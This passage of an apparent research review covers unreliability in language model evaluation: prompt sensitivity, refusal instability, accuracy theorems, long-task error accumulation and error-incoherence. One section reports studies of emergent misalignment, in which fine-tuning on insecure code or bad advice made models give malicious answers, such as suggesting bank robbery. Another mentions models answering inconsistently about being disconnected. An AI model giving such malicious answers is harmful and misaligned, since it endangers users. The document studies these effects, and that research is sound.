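In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. A simple scoring program may look for exact wording, or compare the probabilities that a model gives to each option letter. It can mark a right answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to write that answer in another form.

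The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

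A language model judge isn't always necessary. The rule-based scoring for the mathematics benchmark accepted equivalent expressions, and measured sensitivity was almost as low as with the judge. Verma's scoring experiment in the previous section also shows how much the scoring rule matters.

This is strong evidence against large swings in benchmark averages, but Hua and colleagues also found that individual answers changed between templates. They had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

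Hua and colleagues see these figures as further evidence that templates hardly matter. They are right about benchmark averages, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. But a 27% chance that at least one of 12 reasonable templates changes the result is a serious problem for a user with one question. The study used greedy decoding but did not control the infrastructure, so some of those changes may come from rounding on an ordinary server.

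The objection also doesn't account for the date questions that Errica and colleagues found. A sentence explaining what "Number" means would help a model that had misunderstood the category, but it wouldn't fix a faulty scoring program.

### Refusals that change with the seed or the wording

Scoring errors also affect tests of refusals. Many studies count a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with judged refusals on recent models. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and judging gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave the lower rate, 7.0% against 11.5%, because the model declined in a more conversational style.

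Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model. Among the study's 7,664 prompts, Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and the classifier blocked another 794 prompts before they reached the model. A tester who counts both together and then studies only the model's weights would not find the cause of about half the refusals.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how refusals vary with the seed and temperature when the wording of a request stays fixed. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests produced responses with different labels across the 20 runs.

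At temperature 1, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds ranged from 12.6% to 23.6%. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, it was still 4.9% to 12.0%. Part of this comes from the ordinary server, on which Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five greedy runs for only 17.6% of the requests. Another part comes from noise in the judge, which gave different labels to identical text in at least 9 of the 81 label changes for that model.

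Many of the changes were also mild, between a partial answer and a refusal. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, while requests about self-harm were stable throughout. He suggests that safety training clearly establishes how models should respond to requests about self-harm, but not to requests for copyrighted text.

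These results matter for safety tests that run each prompt once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy run agreed with the majority of five greedy runs 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 90.3%.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) instead varied the wording. They built a set of about 10,000 prompts by writing five variants of each of 2,000 originals, all meant to be harmless. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it accepted. They calculated a confusion score from differences in the words, word probabilities and the model's overall uncertainty about the text.

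Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.65% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals had a high confusion score, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude from this that models with equal refusal rates can behave very differently.

The conclusion is plausible, but this contrast exaggerates the difference. The models' average scores were fairly close, at 0.737 and 0.670, and a cut-off near the higher average turned that gap into a hundredfold difference. The score also rises when two prompts have different words in the same positions, which is weak evidence of inconsistent refusals. The researchers detected refusals by phrase matching, and their similarity test for new wordings was loose, with a minimum of 0.60 on a scale that ends at 1. The number of paraphrase groups with both refused and accepted prompts would be easier to interpret.

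Paraphrases also serve as a control when a tester changes a prompt's meaning on purpose. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that models refused more often when the prompt claimed that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. To check that the claim itself caused this rather than its phrasing, the researchers reworded the claims and tested them on 200 prompts about sexual matters. Llama's refusals hardly changed between the two versions of the lawyer's claim (11 and 12), but those of Apertus, another open model, rose from 34 to 57. In every case tested, models refused far more often with a claim than without one, so the claim matters, but the size of its effect can depend heavily on the wording.

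### How lessons about bad code spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of a model generalising more broadly than expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their main figures as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how widely the behaviour spread.

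The most informative control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Models trained on this version showed little of the broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The two versions differed in what they implied about the assistant, which gave dangerous code to an unsuspecting user in the original and helped a student learn about flaws in the control.

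Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it was not specific to code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests per field and three training seeds for each data set. Bad advice in every field caused broad misalignment, while matching sets of good advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

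The same group found the effect in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in four fields, and significant misalignment appeared in many of them. Mild misalignment also appeared when only some of the training data was bad, with 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers wrong.

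To explain this, Wang and colleagues looked for changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers.

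They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character when it first trains on large amounts of text. Training on bad advice then makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too. Both "give bad car advice" and "be the sort of character who gives bad advice" fit the examples, and the model learns more of the broader rule than intended.

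Nadaf tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read identical responses with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences gave a small set of directions in that activity that represent who is speaking. When he blocked those directions throughout the harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

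This is good evidence that the model already had an internal representation of character that fine-tuning can use. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment does not show that a developer could remove the broad effect and keep the narrow training. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the result of the educational control in its written answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measure, based on how the first training step changed the probabilities of good and bad answers, did favour the insecure code. The control that makes the original result so striking is therefore not yet well established for a model of this size.

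Other studies suggest that a change of character is only part of the explanation. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A model playing a single coherent villain would not usually describe itself as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

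The form of the training data also seems to matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did.

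In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used human answers to chemistry questions as training data. The answers that readers had voted down most caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular answers caused some. Bad characters probably don't explain the misalignment caused by the popular answers. Further training may have overwritten some of the model's earlier safety training, a possibility the paper also discusses.

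Zhang and colleagues then tried several schedules for how fast the model learned, but none let it fit the narrow data equally well without changing its other behaviour. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model learns the general form of misalignment more easily than the narrow one. This would explain why models so often learn the broad rule even though the training data don't require it.

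The persona explanation has the best experimental support so far, since adding or removing the relevant features changes the behaviour as expected. But the explanation still doesn't predict which questions will get bad answers. Misalignment varies between questions, and Zhang and colleagues could explain only 20% to 50% of that variation from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

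The damage can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original level.

### When accurate networks must be unstable

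The experiments so far show that trained models can be unstable, but not whether a better training method could always prevent instability. The 2025 theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić concerns networks that sort inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of at least two numbers between 0 and 1. The networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The number of layers and units stays fixed as the amount of data grows.

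According to the theorem, the following holds with probability above $1-\mathrm{p}$ for infinitely many classification tasks with suitable data distributions. Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and validation data correctly, but every network of that size, however it is trained, misclassifies points extremely close to at least $q$ of the data points. Changing only two numbers in the input is enough to cause such an error. A stable and accurate network exists for the same data, but it has a different size.

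The guarantee applies once the total number of training and validation points reaches

$$C \max\Bigl\{\mathrm{p}^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\bigl[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\bigr]^{3/2}\Bigr\},$$

where $N_1, \dots, N_{L-1}$ are the numbers of units in the hidden layers and $C$ is a constant. A ReLU network builds its answer from flat pieces, and its size limits how many it can have. As the data grow, these tasks need more pieces than the network has. It can still get every data point right by using a feature that happens to match the labels there, but that feature fails right beside them.

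The size condition makes this result much narrower than the conclusion Bastounis and colleagues draw from it, that standard deep learning offers no remedy for instability. For two hidden layers of 100 units and $q = 1$, the bracketed part is about a million, a realistic number of data points. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, it is about $10^{45}$, far more than any data set could contain. Unless the constant is extraordinarily small, the theorem does not establish that a deep network of ordinary size must be unstable on real data. It also concerns tasks constructed for the proof, and does not show how many practical tasks resemble them.

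According to another theorem in the same paper, for certain standard training problems, a network that nearly minimises the training error exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute it with probability greater than 1/2. This rules out a general guarantee that training will find a good network whenever one exists, but it doesn't show that training fails on ordinary problems.

The 2023 paper by Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues studies networks whose last step outputs one of two classes. It proves that, for a large family of constructed distributions, such a network can make no errors on the training or test data and yet be unstable at nearly half of those points. With 1,000 data points, the theorem implies that at least 400 are almost certain to be unstable. If each input consists of ten numbers, a small random change to an unstable point has at least a 99.9% chance of flipping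 the answer.

In this case, a stable network with the same architecture also makes no errors on the same data, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable network. Counting errors therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, in training or in testing. The difficulty arises because the unstable network's boundary between the classes runs exactly through data points, which an error count does not reveal. The proof shows that the unstable network exists, but not that training would usually find it.

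Checking stability at every available data point helps, but the theorem shows that, for some distributions, a network can pass this check and still be unstable at a point that turns up later. The number of data points needed to minimise this risk grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, according to Bastounis and colleagues.

Neither set of theorems applies directly to language models. They concern arbitrarily small changes to numbers, while the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a token. They also cover simple networks with two possible answers, whereas a language model has other components and assigns probabilities to thousands of tokens. The theorems therefore don't show that a language model must change its answer when someone rewords a question, or how often it will. Testers have to measure that rate by sampling rewordings, and the result holds only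 for the kinds of rewording they sampled.

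## How small differences grow over many steps

A model's error rate on single questions isn't enough to predict how it will do on a task with a hundred steps. In the simplest case, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and any failure makes the whole task fail, so the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. Over 100 steps, that chance is 37% when $p = 0.99$ and 90% when $p = 0.999$.

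Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the number of steps $H$ that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A small gain in accuracy on single steps can therefore produce a large gain on long tasks. Small errors in the accuracy estimate also make forecasts unreliable. If a tester's estimate of 99% could be wrong by half a percentage point either way, the success rate over 100 steps could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

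The formula assumes that errors are never corrected. If an agent corrects nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A failed test or an error message often makes such corrections possible. Without such outside feedback, models do not reliably correct their own reasoning and can make it worse, according to research cited in the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026).

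The formula also assumes that steps are independent, but an early mistake can spoil later steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a filter missing from a database query. The agent reuses the faulty result at each later step, so its work is consistent but wrong. Some steps also matter more than others, because one bad choice of method can make fifty correct calculations useless.

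### Finding the step that settles the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that a few tokens have an outsized effect on how a text ends. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome.

To look for these tokens, they had GPT-3.5 answer a question and then went back through its answer. At each token, they took the alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and had the model continue from each of them 30 times. A second model extracted the final answers, which let them estimate how likely each final answer was at every point in the text. They then used a statistical test to find sudden changes in the estimate.

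One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the model's most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one. At that token, the model wrote "Mia", and from then on its most likely answer was Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so measuring it only at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

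Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one sudden change ranged from zero, on a task about coin flips, to 63%, on a task that asks for the last letters of four names. It was 27% for school mathematics and 43% for a general knowledge test. Some of these changes occurred at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening bracket. The method may exaggerate the changes because it weights each continuation by its probability. Random draws already favour probable continuations, so weighting them again can let a few of the 30 continuations dominate the estimate.

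In long reasoning, whole sentences are easier to study than tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 responses, averaging 144 sentences each, from a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. The researchers had the model write 100 new continuations from the start of each sentence. They then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning.

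Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations scored highest under an older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once. The results are compatible, because a plan can determine a calculation long before the model carries it out. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by allowing four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three, so this plan leads to a wrong answer even if the multiplication is correct.

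Removing a sentence only once can mislead researchers about its importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back a deleted idea later in the text, so the paper counts how many times a researcher must remove an idea before it stops returning.

A tester can use resampling on any question with a checkable answer. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a continuation from step $t$ ends correctly. If the model draws its tokens at random with the same settings throughout, the average of $q_{t+1}$ over all possible next steps equals $q_t$. It follows that

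$$\mathrm{E}\Bigl[\sum_t (q_{t+1}-q_t)^2\Bigr] = q_0(1-q_0).$$

The right side is the within-question variance, and the left side divides it among the steps. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the total is 0.25. A sentence that moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 contributes 0.16, while one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.52 contributes 0.0004.

Resampling is expensive and its estimates are noisy. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each answer they analysed. With 100 continuations at each point, a change of less than about 14 percentage points between neighbouring points could be due to chance. A tester can save money by first resampling at every tenth sentence, then resampling at more points where the probability changed most.

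Many answers have no deciding step. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, but the models that Zhou and colleagues tested either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on most problems. In such cases, $q_t$ is probably close to 0 or 1 from the start.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A rounding difference usually changes a greedy text only at a near-tie, such as the one between "know" and "have". What happens after that depends on the model's later reasoning:

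$$P(\text{answer changes}) = P(\text{text changes}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{text changed}).$$

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models with greedy decoding in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. TinyLlama, a very small model, produced different text in the two formats for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. At the steps where the texts split, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied in BF16. At comparable steps in the answers that did not change, the median gap was 5.9.

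The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the steps that flipped from those that didn't. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the model's near-ties determine where rounding has an effect.

Results from a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, show how much the second stage can vary between tasks. On the mathematics problems, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct in 19% of cases. On a programming benchmark, about 74% of the model's texts changed, but only 2.4% of its programs went from passing to failing or the reverse. A program can usually do the same job with different variable names or layout, whereas a changed token in a chain of arithmetic more often leads to a different result.

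Higher precision makes texts separate later, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares reasoning on different types of GPU. In BF16, when texts differed, the first difference came after an average of 65 to 208 tokens. With FP32 arithmetic, this average rose to as much as 3,551 tokens on one benchmark. Smaller rounding errors change the chosen token only when the top candidates' scores are closer together, which happens less often.

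Knowing that two tokens are nearly tied doesn't tell an engineer which one will win. Islam and colleagues adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt "The capital of France is" until a model's top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then made much smaller changes in a fine grid and recorded the winning token at each point. About 16% of neighbouring points had different winners, and the regions where each token won were broken into hundreds of scattered fragments. Larger changes to the input had more regular effects because they outweighed the rounding error.

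Testers can use infrastructure noise to measure how sensitive a model is to small disturbances. A tester sends the same greedy request to an ordinary server several times, or runs it once in BF16 and once in FP16, and finds the first token that differs. Then, on a repeatable server, the tester samples many continuations from each version of the text up to and including that token. If both versions lead to the same mix of final answers, the disturbance has died out. If the mixes differ, that token is a fork, a point where a small difference changes which answers the model is likely to reach.

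But comparing repeated greedy runs misses most forks. In one physics question from Bigelow and colleagues, the model gave "9" a 54% probability of being the first digit of its result and "8" a 29% probability, and this digit decided the final answer. Rounding will rarely close such a large gap, so greedy runs could agree every time even when random sampling often gives another answer.

### Mistakes that stay in the transcript

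When a model makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text it reads at the next step. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fail that often. The researchers scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total did not count against the model again, but accuracy still fell from turn to turn.

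To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with an invented history with a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models that answered without reasoning first were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell when it contained errors. This may happen because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

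Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Working out each turn afresh may also have helped, since their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. Asking models to check their previous totals had mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past.

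Reasoning also allowed models to do far more steps at once. When Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than six.

Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. These figures are rough because a description cannot show whether early mistakes caused the later ones.

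A related experiment shows that an error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records without reasoning. At each step, the model had to number the record, add two integers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Across 20 runs, it numbered the records correctly in all 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one record number in the history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

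The difficulty of a step can also change during a task, in which case no single value of $p$ describes the task. In the same experiment, the error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The additional errors involved codes from much more than 40 steps earlier, or new codes that the model wrongly identified as repeats. The model was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier.

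Deleting an agent's mistakes from its history, as these results might suggest doing, can backfire if a mistake has already changed something outside the transcript. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a plan, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over from 319 such points. They measured how many of the next few entries were correct when the new model finished.

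Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful information. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered it from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan. The notes and the rewritten histories differed in several ways, including who appeared to be speaking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness, but it does show that a history without visible errors can be worse than one with them.

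### Testing a constant failure rate

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes an agent's ability by its time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. This is the formula $p^n$ with minutes instead of steps. If the 50% horizon is $T_{50}$, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

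$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

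The ratio between the two horizons gives a simple test of this proposal, using figures that METR has reported.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction from a constant failure rate | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's older set of tasks | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

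Ord regarded a ratio of 0.25 between the 80% and 50% horizons as close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data. The later ratios are much harder to reconcile with it. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, not 27. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the ratios were already between 0.17 and 0.25.

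A low ratio could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or that the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones, each with a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a February 2026 post in which Ord reached the first conclusion and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord had mentioned the second possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

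Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 60% of tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 24 minutes. The overall success rate is

$$S(t) = 0.6 \times 2^{-t/16} + 0.4 \times 2^{-t/0.4},$$

with $t$ in hours. It falls to 80% at about 22 minutes, when the agent is failing nearly half of the hard tasks. It doesn't reach 50% until about 4 hours 13 minutes, because by then the agent fails almost all the hard tasks and the easy ones decline slowly. The ratio is 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5. The agent seems to become more reliable on longer tasks only because its remaining successes are nearly all on easy ones.

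Zhao proves that this explanation is always available for curves of the kind METR fits when the ratio is 0.25 or less, so we can't tell from the success curve alone whether the failure rate falls during a task. Running the same tasks several times gives more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. Similarly, four attempts at tasks a quarter as long as the 50% horizon should all succeed half the time.

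An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that the horizon for four successes in METR's data was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual one. Attempts at the same task have more similar outcomes than a mix of constant rates would predict. Zhao's own analysis of the older tasks supports the same conclusion. If several assumptions hold, it rules out both a constant rate and one that never rises for all five leading models, including Opus 4.5.

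Some of those assumptions are doubtful. The analysis requires the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length, and researchers cannot confirm this from METR's data. The result was also weaker on METR's newer tasks. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the result disappeared for all ten leading models. Even the stronger result has two possible explanations. Errors may accumulate within a task, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

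The choice of statistical model matters most for people who need high reliability. Assuming a constant failure rate gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about seven seconds. METR warned in its original paper that its data were too limited to measure horizons even at 95%.

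## Telling consistent failures from inconsistent ones

An agent that completes half of its tasks may fail the same half every time, or it may have an even chance of success on every task. In the first case, the operator can learn which tasks not to give it. In the second, the operator can check the result and try again. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the operator can tell them apart by having the agent attempt the same tasks repeatedly.

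### Splitting a model's error in two

Suppose a fixed model attempts one task many times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and succeeds with probability $p$. The average squared difference between its score and the target of 1 equals its failure rate, which has two parts:

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

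Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance measures how much its attempts scatter around that average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many models trained on different data or with different seeds. Here the weights stay fixed, so the variance is the within-question variance described in an earlier section.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $i$:

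$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the chance that, after a failed attempt picked at random, a second attempt at the same task would succeed. A value of 0 means that every retry fails, and a value near 1 means that almost every retry succeeds.

Here are two invented models with 100 questions each.

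| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates | 100% on 20 questions, 50% on 80 | 90% on all 100 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Model B fails a quarter as often as model A, and its results vary less than half as much. Its error-incoherence is still higher because it has almost no bias. A reader who sees only that ratio could easily mistake B for the less reliable model.

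### The *Hot Mess* experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this ratio in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. Such systems might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, which would appear as bias, or they might act inconsistently, which would appear as variance. In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested the commercial reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion weights. These were among the leading models at the time.

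The tests included multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On SWE-bench, the researchers scored every unit test separately, so a program could be partly right.

They grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned on average and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on all these kinds of test. On SWE-bench, where they measured length in actions instead of tokens, o3-mini had the lowest starting level and the steepest rise. Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly identical levels and slopes, although the larger ones made fewer mistakes.

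Some of the safety questions were open-ended, with no single correct answer. For these, the researchers converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers to the same question were spread. The spread also grew with reasoning length in most cases. On a multiple-choice question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers across samples, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

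Questions that take a long time are usually hard, and accuracy was lower on them. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Error-incoherence can differ widely even when accuracy is equal. Of the two models with 70% accuracy in the section on attribution, the one that always fails the same questions has an error-incoherence of 0, and the other has 0.7.

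Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest MMLU questions in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models. The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. In a blog post that they revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent", which describes the results better. The work by Tan and colleagues in the first section even suggests that incoherence falls with size, since errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models while consistent errors did not.

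The clearest effect of size came from an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably. But the networks used greedy decoding, so the variance comes from different starting points instead of repeated attempts. The final positions were scattered, but the experiment did not test whether a second run from the same point would end elsewhere.

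The paper also includes an opinion survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single goal explains their behaviour. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for having a single goal. This is weak support for the main claim, because someone with many goals may still do any one task the same way every time.

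### What the variance includes

Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence figures do not separate sampling noise from other sources of variation. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question 30 times, taking three samples with each of ten different sets of example questions placed before it, so both the input and the sampling seed varied. For GPQA, they did count separately how often each kind of change altered the answer.

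The computing conditions also varied. The commercial models ran through their providers' interfaces, and the researchers don't describe a repeatable setup for serving Qwen3. This probably makes little difference to the multiple-choice results, because infrastructure can change which answer a given seed produces without changing how often each answer appears, as the section on attribution explained.

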